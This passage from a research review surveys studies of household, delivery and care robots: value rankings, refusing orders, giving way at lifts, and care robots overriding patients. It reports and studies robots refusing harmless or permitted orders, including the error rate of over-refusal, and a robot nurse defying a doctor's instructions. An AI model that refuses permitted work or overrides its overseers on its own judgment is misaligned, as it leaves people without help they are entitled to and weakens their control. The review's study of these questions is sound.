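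The countries disagreed about the other two actions. Americans firmly rejected doing nothing, but Chinese participants rated it above interrupting. This is the largest difference between the countries in the published results (partial eta squared 0.39), and it may have little to do with values. Li and colleagues point out that food allergies are less common in Asian countries and that people there take them less seriously. Two participants who care equally about safety may give opposite answers if only one of them thinks a food allergy can kill.

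The hallway scenario has a different flaw. A robot that has learned to keep right meets someone walking towards it on the same side. Participants in both countries wanted it to move over, and they liked "keeps right" even less when the other person was elderly or disabled. However, two of the three actions are the same movement to the left, once to protect the person and once to accommodate them. Nobody watching could tell which norm the robot was following unless it explained itself, which a robot in a hallway does not usually do. The ratings can show that people want the robot to give way, but the comparison between safety and accommodation only compares its reasons for doing so.

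### Honesty, tact and obedience

On average, Americans preferred a robot to give an honest opinion of an outfit, while Chinese participants preferred a tactful one. The Chinese preference depended on whose outfit it was. Chinese participants preferred tact when the outfit belonged to the robot's owner (5.40 for tact, 4.16 for honesty) or the owner's friend (5.63 and 4.20), but honesty when it belonged to a stranger (4.47 and 5.61). Their honesty score for strangers was slightly above the American average. The wearer's relationship to the owner made no significant difference among Americans.

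Li and colleagues infer from this that users expect a robot to tell white lies to its owner's friends. But the participants had rated a tactful remark, and a robot can be tactful without lying, for example by saying that the blue jacket suited its owner better.

In the accident scenario, the robot has seen an accident for which its owner may be responsible, and a third party is investigating. Participants preferred a robot that gives evidence only on the owner's instruction to one that always tells the truth. They liked least a robot that speaks up only when it helps the owner. People who would want the robot to disclose everything could also choose the robot that waits for instructions, since they could order it to do so. Its popularity therefore suggests that participants wanted to stay in control of the robot, but not necessarily to hide anything. Self-interest played some part, at least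 among Americans, who rated "always tells the truth" at 4.70 when the owner was not responsible for the accident and at 3.99 when the owner was.

These figures also contradict the paper's general conclusion that Americans gave higher ratings to robots that always tell the truth. The average for both countries together, 4.71, is higher than either American figure, so the Chinese average must be higher still, at about 5.0. Americans were keener than Chinese participants on honesty about clothes but less keen on honesty about accidents.

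When a robot ordering groceries did not know something, such as which payment method to use, people in both countries wanted it to ask instead of searching the purchase history, though Chinese participants minded the search less. Li and colleagues treat asking as a way of protecting data, but some participants may just have wanted to pay with a different card that time.

### How far the comparison between countries holds

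The Americans were nearly ten years older than the Chinese participants on average (40.6 against 30.9), and 51 per cent of them were women, compared with 64 per cent of the Chinese sample. Li and colleagues compared the countries without adjusting for either difference. Sex cannot explain much of the gap between the countries, because men and women would have to differ by more than six points, the full range of the scale, to produce the 0.79-point gap on barging into the bathroom. Age could explain that gap if ratings differed by 0.8 points per decade, which would be a strong effect but not an absurd one for a question about privacy and manners. Age is much less likely to explain the 2.55-point gap on ignoring an allergy.

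Some of the gaps may also come from differences in how people use the rating scale, since the Chinese averages in the table all lie between 3.34 and 5.35, while the American ones run from 1.66 to 5.97. The two groups look more alike in how they ranked the actions. Both thought the robot should give way in the hallway, ask about the groceries and tell only the owner about the allergy. They disagreed about the outfit, which of the two other actions at dinner was worse, and perhaps the bathroom.

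Li and colleagues attribute the differences to stronger social norms in China, greater concern there with how others see a person, and an American tendency to see robots as machines that follow orders. Respect for social rules would explain why Chinese participants rated keeping right in the hallway and staying silent at dinner higher. But they still preferred a robot that broke the hallway rule to one that followed it.

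The six published scenarios contain only 15 of the 39 actions. Li and colleagues had limited space and published the findings they considered most informative, so the other nine scenarios may well show weaker preferences or smaller differences between the countries. They called their results preliminary. Other researchers have still found the list of norms useful. For example, *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses it to classify the choices AI models make in household scenes.

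All six scenarios also cast the participant as the robot's owner. This matters most in the dinner and accident scenarios, where someone else could be worse off. A guest with a severe allergy might prefer an interruption to relying on a distracted host. Someone injured in the accident is unlikely to want the owner to decide whether the robot may give evidence. The survey therefore provides good evidence of what people want from a robot they own, but little about what they would want from a neighbour's.

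### Thirty scenarios spoken by a robot

A laboratory study in Italy used another method and seems to have found a different order of priorities. In *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot* (Ciupińska, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025), iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, described 30 household scenarios aloud to participants. Each scenario included an action that violated privacy, freedom or social norms, to varying degrees. Participants were most willing to accept violations of freedom, followed by privacy and then social norms. The first version of the study, *From labs to living rooms* (2024), reported the same order.

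Although privacy ranked in the middle, people were not indifferent to it. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) report that participants moderately disagreed with the privacy violations. Participants also considered freedom, citing autonomy as well as data protection and household norms when they explained why they had rejected an action.

Ciupińska and colleagues also timed the answers because they wanted an implicit measure, one that does not depend on people reporting their own values accurately. People who want to seem principled can choose a principled answer, but they have less control over how long they take. Participants took longer as the violations became more severe, which the team interprets as a sign of greater mental effort.

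That interpretation is reasonable, but slow answers can have other causes. Severe violations may be more unusual and so take listeners longer to picture. One might even have expected people to refuse the worst behaviour fastest. Response times varied with the severity of the violation, whereas the order of the three values came from what people said they would accept. The timing therefore supports the idea that participants noticed the difference between mild and severe violations, but it is not separate evidence that they care more about social norms than about privacy.

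For the later version of the study, the team repeated the experiment with a human in place of the robot and found the same order, so the order is unlikely to be specific to robots. But the scenarios about social norms may have described worse behaviour than those about freedom, and people would then object to them more whoever was speaking. This is hard to rule out because there is no common unit for comparing the seriousness of a breach of privacy with that of a breach of manners.

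### Can both studies be right?

The two studies' findings seem to differ most sharply on social rules. In the survey by Li and colleagues, robots that followed the rule were often unpopular. Respondents in both countries disliked the robot that kept right in the hallway, and Americans gave their lowest rating to the one that stayed silent out of good manners. In the iCub study, by contrast, participants considered breaking social norms the worst thing a robot could do.

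The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues always set a rule against a competing concern, such as an elderly person who needs to get past, so their ratings show how much people would give up to keep the rule. Ciupińska and colleagues graded only the violations, so their results show how much people mind a violation. Someone can strongly dislike interruptions at dinner and still want one if it would prevent serious harm to a guest.

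Freedom is harder to reconcile, because it is not among the survey's ten norms. The closest findings are that participants wanted the robot to ask before using their payment details and to wait for their permission before giving evidence. These suggest, contrary to the iCub result, that participants cared about deciding for themselves. Wasielewska discusses research on nursing robots that also found that people dislike violations of a patient's autonomy. "Freedom" may be too broad a category. Few people would tolerate a robot that locks the front door as readily as one that keeps telling its owner to turn off the television, though both interfere with freedom.

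### Is there a general ranking?

Schwartz holds that values apply across situations, but Liscio (2022) argues that a person's priorities among them may change with the context. A robot may therefore be unable to rely on a single order of priorities for each person. Someone might value freedom over safety in general but put safety first during a pandemic. Some values do not arise in some contexts. On social media, for example, privacy matters but physical health is rarely relevant. Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025), from the laboratory that ran the iCub study, similarly stress that moral reasoning depends on the social situation.

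The household evidence is enough to reject the strictest kind of ranking, in which a higher value always overrides a lower one. Even the Americans, who preferred that the robot enter the bathroom without knocking in an emergency, rated knocking first at 4.32, just above the middle of the scale. If safety always overrode privacy, they would have rejected any delay. The Chinese participants had no fixed order for honesty and consideration, since which one they put first depended on whose outfit it was.

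A looser kind of ranking, which gives each value a weight, can stay the same through these reversals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives safety a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 2, and multiplies each weight by how much is at stake. With a burst pipe, the delay from knocking might risk 1 unit of harm, while entering without knocking takes away 4 units of privacy. Safety counts for 3 and privacy for 8, so the robot should knock. In a fire, the same delay might risk 5 units of harm. With the same weights, safety now counts for 15 and privacy still for 8, so the robot should enter without knocking.

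This model fits Schwartz's stable values and much of the variation that Liscio describes, but it also fits almost any answer unless researchers separately measure how much people think is at stake. Li and colleagues did not ask participants how dangerous they thought the allergy was. The dispute would have been about medicine if Chinese participants who considered the allergy life-threatening had answered like Americans who thought the same, and about values if they had still preferred silence.

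People may also be working out their priorities as they answer. According to Pusceddu and colleagues, focus groups run by Abbo and Belpaeme showed that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might clash with their values, and so do not worry about it. Someone who first considers the problem in a survey may be swayed by the most vivid detail, so a fire may influence their answer more than a burst pipe would.

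The most consistent preferences were for specific behaviours in specific situations. In both countries, people wanted a robot to give way in a hallway, whether it met a healthy adult or someone elderly or disabled, and to ask before looking for payment details. A designer could use either finding without knowing whether people generally put accommodation above compliance, or security above efficiency.

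Privacy is a particularly clear example of a value that needs more than a single rank, because people may care about some kinds of privacy more than others. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* (2024), an ethical analysis of a care robot, cites a distinction between informational, physical, psychological and social privacy. Someone may be strict about a robot entering the bathroom, which affects physical privacy, but relaxed about it seeing their purchase history, which affects informational privacy. For *Our business, not the robot's* (2024), researchers asked parents and children how comfortable they would be with a home robot called Haru in several parts of the house, from shared rooms such as the kitchen to a child's bedroom. They drew on the theory that comfort with sharing information depends on the setting, the kind of information and who receives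 it.

Interviews with people who might need a robot's help gave similar results. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* (2025), seven participants had no privacy concerns, although they knew that the robot navigated by camera and that remote operators could connect through it. Two others disliked the idea of someone looking into their home without telling them, and suggested a legal ban and a log they could check. The seven unconcerned participants also liked the idea of a light or sound to announce that an operator was connecting. The group was small, and its members may have been more forgiving than most people because they were talking about a robot they might want. But the two who objected were worried about secret observation, and a light and a log would address much of that worry without making the robot less useful.

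## When may a robot refuse an order or insist on its own task?

A home robot that asks before looking up someone's payment details lets that person decide. Robots will sometimes have to refuse an order, such as one to carry boiling oil past small children. A robot may also continue its own task when a person is in the way, for example when a delivery robot and a resident with heavy shopping reach a small lift together. In surveys, people strongly approve of a robot refusing a dangerous order, but they expect a delivery robot to wait its turn.

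### Grounds for refusing

Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, argue that robots able to understand language will inevitably receive commands that could harm people, and must be able to reject them. Deciding which reasons justify a refusal, and whether the person may then insist, is harder. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose an answer based on argument rather than a survey.

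| Ground for refusing | Example | May the user insist? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Making a sandwich when there is no food in the house | No |
| Danger to the user | Taking a risk that the user has accepted | Yes |
| Danger to others | Endangering workers near an industrial robot | No |
| Damage to the robot | Driving a robot taxi off-road | Only in an emergency |
| Illegality | Making an illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes |
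| Immorality | Sending phishing emails | Yes |
| Efficiency | Cleaning a spill that another robot is due to clean | Only in an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that people can accept a risk to themselves but not on behalf of a nearby worker. Because they see a machine as primarily a tool, they think users should be able to make a robot break a law or a moral rule, as long as the users understand what they are doing and take on the liability.

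The table allows an override for phishing emails, but the paper's reasoning about nearby workers would forbid it, because phishing harms people who never agreed to the risk. The paper is also inconsistent about danger to the user. Its summary lets the user insist, but its discussion of a robot guide dog does not let the blind owner insist on "go" when a car is running a red light.

Survey evidence covers only some of these grounds, and it covers danger best. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) gave 54 people ten short scenarios set in places such as hospitals, warehouses and offices. In each, someone gives a robot a clearly risky command, such as carrying a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Participants then read one of three responses, chosen at random for each scenario. The robot either obeyed despite the risk, refused "empathically" by expressing worry that someone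 could be harmed, or refused "constructively" by offering a safer way to do the job, such as fetching a dolly.

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the robot averaged 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused empathically and 6.20 when it refused constructively. Participants also judged the constructive refusals safest. Trust was far higher when the robot refused than when it obeyed, but the difference of 0.09 between the two kinds of refusal is too small to help a designer choose between them.

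The participants had a mean age of 22 and mostly lived in Ukraine. Of the sample, 63 per cent were men, and 41 per cent had some earlier contact with robotics. Kuzmenko and Shvai treat their estimates as provisional for this reason. People who know about robots may more readily believe that one has judged a load correctly, and an older person who cannot fetch things unaided might be less pleased if it refused. Still, another group's views would have to be very different to reverse a gap of three points.

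The choice of scenarios limits the study more. Every command was dangerous, so every refusal was right, and no participant judged a robot that refused a harmless order. Kuzmenko and Shvai warn that over-refusal erodes trust, and they use the ratings to build a simulation in which robots learn when to refuse. But formulas generate the "trust" in the simulation, so it provides no further evidence of public opinion. Participants also never saw a robot simply say no. A bare refusal might have scored nearly as well, since the other robot was about to lift a crate it could drop.

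Studies of robot refusals tend to use orders that both break a rule and have a victim, such as searching someone's wallet or tampering with pay, so they provide little evidence about illegality alone. An order to make an illegal U-turn on an empty street would separate the two, since nobody is there to be hurt. People might well want a robot taxi to obey that order, particularly on the way to a hospital.

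### When someone else has a prior claim

A robot may also refuse because another person's wishes come first, as when a robot nurse has orders from a doctor. The Open Roboethics initiative asked its readers about two such cases in 2015. Emma, who is 68 and an alcoholic, orders her care robot to fetch her a drink, although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Jack, who is 42, severely obese and recovering from a stroke, asks his robot for junk food against medical advice. Readers rated how often the robot should obey, from "never" to "always", both when the patient owned it and when someone else did.

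The initiative described the 325 responses it received in Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015). In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought a robot that belonged to the patient should obey at least some of the time, but fewer than half thought so when the robot belonged to someone else. Almost half of those who had answered "always" for the patient's own robot switched to "never" when someone else owned it.

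When the poll asked directly whether ownership should matter, however, respondents split evenly. Some who said it shouldn't may have changed their answers because of what ownership implied about the robot's purpose and who was responsible for it. A hospital probably sends a robot home with a patient to carry out a treatment plan, and it may be responsible for what the robot does. Respondents could think the hospital's instructions come first without believing that whoever paid for a robot may decide what Emma drinks. A poll that kept the owner the same and varied who gave the robot its instructions would show which of the two mattered.

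The respondents were volunteers, so the proportions may be far from those in the general public. The shift between the two versions is better evidence, because the same people answered both. But they could see exactly what had changed, and the invitation had primed them to care about it. Readers of the Open Roboethics initiative's *Should ownership influence decision making of a care robot?* learned that some voters in an earlier poll had wanted a driverless car to protect its passenger because the passenger had bought it.

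Some respondents suggested practical compromises in their comments. One said the robot could refuse once or twice, with some caring words, and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to program the robot together, which would settle in advance whose wishes come first.

### How to word a refusal

People who agree that a robot should refuse may still dislike how it does so. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019), 58 Americans watched videos of a humanoid robot teaching two students the game Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot declines either by gently asking whether the student is sure about the request or by rebuking the student and calling the request wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and refusal.

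Participants considered the rebuke too harsh a response to the request for a hint. Only this combination clearly made the robot less likeable, with the data about 96 times more probable if likeability had changed than if it had not. The gentle question about the wallet may have been too soft, but the evidence for that was weak and the robot did not become less likeable. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the severity of a refusal should match how wrong the request is, and that a robot should err on the gentle side when in doubt.

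A gentle refusal can be confusing, though, if the robot only hints at it. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues showed 200 online participants, mostly from North America, short videos of a robot working with two people. When one person leaves, the other asks the robot to tamper with payment codes, help cheat at the task, join in bullying or play a prank. The robot responds in one of four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

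| Style of response | How appropriate | How likely to be effective |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Friendly and informal | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Formal, with apologies and reference to rules | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Vague hint | 5.14 | 4.05 |

The formal style scored highest for appropriateness and about the same as the blunt one for effectiveness. One participant complained that some of the robot's replies were neither a yes nor a no. These results support an earlier laboratory experiment by Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) with 31 engineering students, who also preferred direct language.

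The students' ratings suggested that the best style of refusal depends on the offence. In the larger sample, the evidence was against this for effectiveness and inconclusive for appropriateness, even though participants rated tampering with pay as much more wrong than the prank (6.52 against 3.57). This weakens the case for adjusting every refusal to the severity of the request. Jackson and colleagues' participants may have objected to the moral scolding in the rebuke rather than its directness. If so, a robot could refuse both the thief and the student who wants a hint plainly and courteously.

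A robot often has more than one reason to refuse an order, such as when the act would cause harm and is also beyond its physical abilities. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, had 97 Americans watch someone tell a small humanoid robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine possible orders and chose one of four refusals for each, for a total of 291 choices. Participants chose the refusal that gave only a moral reason 132 times, the one that gave both moral and physical reasons 126 times, the one that gave only physical reasons 13 times, and the one that gave no reason 20 times.

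In 89 per cent of choices, people wanted the robot to say that the act was wrong, and this preference was almost as strong when the cup was empty. Some thought that talk of throwing accuracy weakened the moral point, and others thought it would discourage the person from asking again. The result probably understates how useful it is to hear about physical limits, because the researchers had already told participants what the robot could do. A new owner who hears only that throwing coffee is wrong might assume that the robot can throw accurately.

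### Approving of refusals, fearing robots that can refuse

People may want a robot to refuse a particular order but still not want robots to be able to refuse orders. In *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), participants in the United States watched a video of robots doing various tasks. The researchers told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to people's jobs, resources and safety, and to what makes humans distinctive. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

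*Robocalypse?*, a German experiment, found a more mixed reaction. In it, 163 university students read about a robot with either high or low autonomy. Those who read about the more autonomous robot felt more torn about it, but they did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings. The difference in how torn they felt was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for another variable.

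Złotowski and colleagues made the robots both more independent and able to disregard commands, so a participant who feared for their job may have been thinking about the independence. The wording "capable of disregarding human commands" also did not specify that the robot would do so only for good reasons, and could equally describe a robot that ignores its owner at random. These two problems may explain why the findings look inconsistent with the trust ratings of about 6 out of 7 for robots that refuse dangerous orders.

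The two attitudes would also be compatible if both descriptions were clearer, because a scenario describes one refusal, while an ability to refuse covers all of them, including the mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household robot receives 1,000 orders a year, ten of them dangerous. It refuses nine of those ten, but it also refuses 3 per cent of the harmless orders because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. About 30 of its roughly 39 refusals a year are therefore wrong. The owner could approve of all nine correct refusals and still want to return the robot.

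If this explains the unease, people should worry less about a robot they can overrule. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interaction* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) provides some support. Participants trusted a robot more when they had more control during a conflict with it, but the robot's explanations made no significant difference to their trust. Hanson and colleagues' participants did want a robot to explain its refusals, though this doesn't show that explanations made them trust it more. The preference for control also fits the survey by Li and colleagues, in which the most popular robot witness to an accident was the one that waited for its owner's instructions.

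However, an override can't remove all the unease. It works well when a robot mistakenly refuses a harmless order or when only the user is at risk. But if the order is to throw hot coffee at a sleeping woman, an override would let the attacker make the robot obey. For such orders, a designer has to choose between a robot that its owner can always control and one that other people can trust. None of these experiments asked the same people about both a justified refusal and a robot's general ability to refuse, so they can't show how many people would give up control to protect others.

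### A robot and a person at the lift

When a robot insists on its own task, the person in its way has usually done nothing wrong. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) drew on negotiation psychology to develop fifteen strategies a robot could use in such a conflict. They grouped the strategies by whether people were likely to feel good, neutral or bad about them, and tested them in two online experiments with a cleaning robot in public and an assistant robot at home. They report that people accepted strategies that suited the robot and the context, and that interpersonal power predicted whether people complied.

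Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) then studied power more closely in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*. They showed 335 native English speakers first-person videos of a humanoid robot delivering food. Participants were 42 years old on average, and 93 per cent had no experience with robots. They had to imagine that they were in a hurry, had heavy shopping and lived in a high-rise building whose only lift was too small to share with the robot. Anyone who let the robot go first actually had to wait in front of the screen for 30 seconds.

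The team told some participants that the robot would give priority to humans, and others that it behaved dominantly and would not always give humans priority. Participants first encountered a silent robot. The second time, the robot either asked politely ("Would you please let me go first?") or gave a command ("Let me go first!"). Either way, it added that it had to deliver the food before it got cold. Participants said whether they would let it go first, then saw it either enter the lift or wait for the next one.

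| What participants expected | What the robot said | What the robot did | Would give way to a silent robot | Would give way after the robot spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would wait | Polite request | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| It would wait | Polite request | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| It would go first | Polite request | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| It would wait | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
| It would wait | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |
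| It would go first | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |

More people in every group were willing to give way after the robot spoke, although the increase from 34 to 50 per cent was not statistically significant. Some of the increase may come from repetition, because the silent encounter always came first. The experiment also can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of explaining, because the robot gave the same reason, "My food is getting cold", whether it asked or commanded. That reason might have worked just as well without the request.

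Participants accepted the robot more, trusted it more and found it more polite when it asked instead of commanding. Asking probably also made people more likely to give way, although Babel and colleagues conclude that it was no more effective, because they compared three pairs of groups and found no significant difference in any of them. The polite robot did better in all three pairs, by 18, 18 and 6 percentage points. On average, 71 per cent of people would have given way to the polite robot and 57 per cent to the commanding one. With about 165 people on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

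People found the robot less acceptable when it took the lift first than when it waited, and asking politely did not make up for going first. Some people expected the robot to wait, but it asked politely and then went first anyway. In this group, those who had meant to take the lift themselves scored 5.60 for reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose, while those who had meant to give way scored 2.43. A polite request followed by pushing in may seem insincere because the robot ignored the answer.

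The highest figure in the table, 83 per cent, comes from people who expected a dominant robot and heard it ask politely. Babel and colleagues infer that people's expectations matter more than the robot's words, and that society may need to stop thinking of service robots as inferior. But someone who expects the robot to enter the lift regardless may let it go first to avoid a contest, not because they approve. The figure was also not statistically significantly different from the 68 per cent among people who heard a polite request from a robot that waited.

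Participants said they would be more willing to give way to a human courier who behaved as the robot did. In the group that heard a polite request and saw the robot wait, for example, 86 per cent would have let the human go first, compared with 68 per cent for the robot. The comparison is rough because they watched the robot on video but had to imagine the human. Similarly, participants in *It Will Not Take Long!* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2022) said they would be more willing to follow a command from a human in the same position.

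Babel and colleagues see this as a difference in social status and ask whether a robot doing a human job should have some of the same rights to priority. A simpler reason to favour the human courier is that they may be tired, in a hurry or short of money, while a robot loses nothing by standing in a lobby. But the customer upstairs loses something by waiting, whether a person or a robot is bringing the meal. If people overlook the customer because they see only the robot, it might help for the robot to mention who is waiting. This would matter most for urgent medicine, but Babel and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to help a robot even when they considered its task the more urgent one.

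### Delivery robots on the pavement

Most people who meet a delivery robot on the pavement are not its customers. In *To Smile or Not to Smile?*, Schneider, Billah and Fitter surveyed 100 people online about two such robots. Half saw a photograph and videos of Starship, a white six-wheeled box about 60 centimetres across, and half saw Dax, a taller robot with a movable head and animated eyes. In one video, a pedestrian gets in the robot's way. Starship swerves and speeds up to get past, while Dax shakes its head.

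Participants rated Dax as warmer and more competent than the other robot, but the camera in its head made them more worried about data storage. They also expected the two robots to affect the community differently. The robots also differ in shape, movement and sound, so the survey can't show whether people prefer a robot that shakes its head at them to one that moves around them. It does suggest that a friendly appearance can make a robot more likeable without making people less suspicious of it.

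In earlier interviews about Starship robots, the same team heard repeated concerns about safety and accessibility. The robots also made it easier for some disabled people to get food. Delivery robots may therefore help some disabled people and obstruct others, so a ban would help one group but disadvantage the other.

People prefer a robot to wait at the lift, but waiting does not always resolve a conflict on the pavement. A robot waiting beside a lift is out of the way, whereas one that stops on a narrow pavement or at a dropped kerb still blocks it. A pedestrian can usually step round the robot, but someone in a wheelchair may have no way past except the road, so a robot that stops could be worse for them than one that hurries by.

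If a delivery robot and a wheelchair user meet where only one can get through, the public would probably want the robot to back up. Li and colleagues' participants wanted a robot in a hallway to move over, especially for someone elderly or disabled, but moving over requires space. Schneider and colleagues asked whether a delivery robot would disturb passers-by or have trouble with obstacles, but not whether the robot or the person should back up when there is no room to pass. Pedestrians who can step off the kerb may not think of this question, so it would be best to ask wheelchair users first.

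## May a care robot override the wishes of the person it looks after?

A patient may order her care robot to fetch alcohol that may harm her, or refuse something that would help her, such as a pill or a walk. In either case, the robot has to choose between her welfare and her autonomy, the right to decide about her own body and treatment.

The case for autonomy is that patients live with a treatment's side effects and may care about things their doctor does not measure. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ethics 4.0* that under the International Council of Nurses' code, nurses should respect a refusal but also consider whether a cognitive or emotional problem prevents the patient from deciding.

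The case for putting welfare first is that people sometimes refuse treatment because they are frightened, confused or in pain, and later regret it. Treatment can also protect autonomy itself. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, conclude that carers can limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. For example, someone who exercises after a stroke, even reluctantly, may be able to live alone for years. But better health nearly always gives a person more choices, so a carer could defend almost any interference this way. The argument is most convincing when treatment would prevent serious harm, the interference is brief and the patient cannot currently weigh up the decision.

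Researchers have mostly studied this conflict through patients who refuse medication. Such refusals are common, and a robot could plausibly hand out tablets. Researchers can also vary how serious the illness is without changing what the robot does. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), for example, Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems described Annie, an elderly woman who one day refuses the medicine her robot reminds her to take.

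### A robot nurse that uses force

The most detailed work on this question is *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues. They began with 30 interviews in nine Finnish care homes. The residents, aged 69 to 97, each heard a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient.

Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened to them. Many were so concerned about this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who could still manage most daily tasks felt more threatened than a few who needed the most care and supposed they would get used to anything.

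The interviewer also asked how they would feel if the nurse were human. Some thought that would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Many others preferred a human, who could ask the doctor why the drug was necessary and explain the reason to the patient. They saw the robot as cold and impossible to negotiate with. A robot that could explain the doctor's reasons might meet part of this objection.

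The interviews could not show how much the robot mattered, because nobody heard a version in which it respected the refusal. To find out, the team ran experiments with a story set in a hospital in 2035. The chief physician orders a nurse called Lena to make sure that a patient in involuntary treatment takes their medicine. The patient refuses, and Lena knows that the drug is not strictly necessary for the patient's well-being.

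The researchers varied two details, which made four versions. Lena was either an experienced human nurse or an advanced robot. Lena either forced the patient to take the drug or defied the doctor and respected the patient's refusal. Each participant read one version and rated ten statements about Lena's conduct, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning greater approval. Three later experiments each added another detail.

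| Detail added | Participants analysed | Where the team recruited them | Partial eta squared for the interaction between nurse and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | A library in Espoo, Finland | 0.03 |
| Whether the nurse was competent | 981 | Online | 0.02 |
| Whether the patient died the next day | 267 | A library in Helsinki | 0.03 |
| Whether the doctor was human or an AI | 500 | Online | 0.06 |

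In the first experiment, participants rated a robot that forced the patient to take the drug 0.97 points lower than a human who did the same. They rated the two about equally for respecting the patient's refusal. This interaction between the type of caregiver and the decision was small, but it appeared in all four experiments, in two languages, both online and in person.

The paper's abstract gives a total of 2,150 participants, but the numbers in the table add up to 1,883. Exclusions cannot explain the gap, because the team recruited only 2,103 people for all four experiments, including the 219 it excluded from the competence experiment, mostly for failing checks or not having native-level English. The gap is exactly 267, which is the size of one of the experiments, so the abstract's total may include that experiment twice. This would not affect the results of any single experiment.

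### Competence, bad luck and AI doctors

Laakasuo and colleagues tested whether people object to a robot using force because they assume that robots are bad at nursing. They described the nurse either as precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. The robot that forced medication scored 0.58 points below the human when both were competent and 0.68 below when both were incompetent, so a reputation for good work did not remove the robot's disadvantage.

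People preferred a competent human nurse to respect the patient's refusal but an incompetent one to follow the doctor's orders, presumably because they did not trust the incompetent nurse's judgement. Yet they wanted even an incompetent robot to respect the refusal. This is odd, because a robot that constantly makes mistakes may also be wrong about whether the patient needs the drug.

In the next experiment, the patient either stayed in the same condition or died of a sudden illness the following day. Participants approved less of the nurse's decision, whichever it was, if the patient died, although the story did not link the death to the decision. Again, they rated the robot lower than the human for using force, by 0.56 points if the patient lived and 0.70 if the patient died.

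The last experiment replaced the chief physician with an AI in half of the stories. Participants rated a robot that obeyed the AI no lower than one that obeyed a human doctor, which doesn't fit the idea that people dislike force more when fewer humans are involved in the decision. But they particularly approved of a robot that defied an AI doctor, rating it 0.66 points higher than the other nurses who respected the refusal.

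People may sometimes judge a robot more favourably than a human for respecting a refusal, rather than judging the two equally. In the experiment with the AI doctor, the robot and the human scored about the same overall, although the robot scored much worse than the human when it used force. The robot must therefore have scored somewhat better than the human when it did not use force. An additional experiment with 403 people recruited through Finnish student unions showed the same pattern.

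It is unclear whether participants gave the robot credit for respecting the patient or for disobeying the doctor, because respecting the patient always meant disobeying the doctor. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people want robots to be able to disobey orders for the sake of moral principles. But participants may have only wanted the patient left alone, and might have been just as happy if the doctor had told the robot to accept the refusal. Adding a condition in which the doctor gives that order would separate the two explanations.

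Participants preferred a competent human nurse to respect a patient's refusal, and the care-home residents were upset about the force even when they forgot who was using it. *Can robots have morals?*, the University of Helsinki's summary for the public, therefore overstates the findings when it describes people as accepting human nurses who overrule a patient.

### What if the patient needs the drug?

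In all these experiments, the nurse knew that the patient could manage without the drug, because the team wanted it to seem beneficial but not essential. This made the case for force unusually weak. Participants who objected may have thought that a patient's refusal should always be respected, or only that this drug was not important enough to force on the patient.

However, the patient was in involuntary treatment, so some readers may have assumed that doctors already had good reason to doubt the patient's judgement. The story left out what the illness was and whether the patient understood the decision, both of which a nurse would want to know first.

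Vanderelst and Willems (2020) provide better evidence on how the seriousness of the illness matters. They recruited 304 Americans online and kept the answers of 223. Each person read eight versions of Annie's story, which differed in the illness that skipping the medicine would cause, from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. Participants then selected, from a list of twelve robot actions, all those they considered permissible. Half of the actions affected Annie's privacy and half her autonomy.

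| What the robot does | Four least severe illnesses | Three most severe illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Asks her again | Widely accepted | Widely accepted |
| Limits her entertainment or movements | Mostly rejected | People disagreed |
| Physically restrains her | Rejected | Rejected |
| Tells a doctor or someone she trusts | People disagreed | Mostly accepted |

Participants also thought the robot should do something if Annie was at risk of acute schizophrenia. So they accepted more interference as her illness became more serious, but they did not accept restraint.

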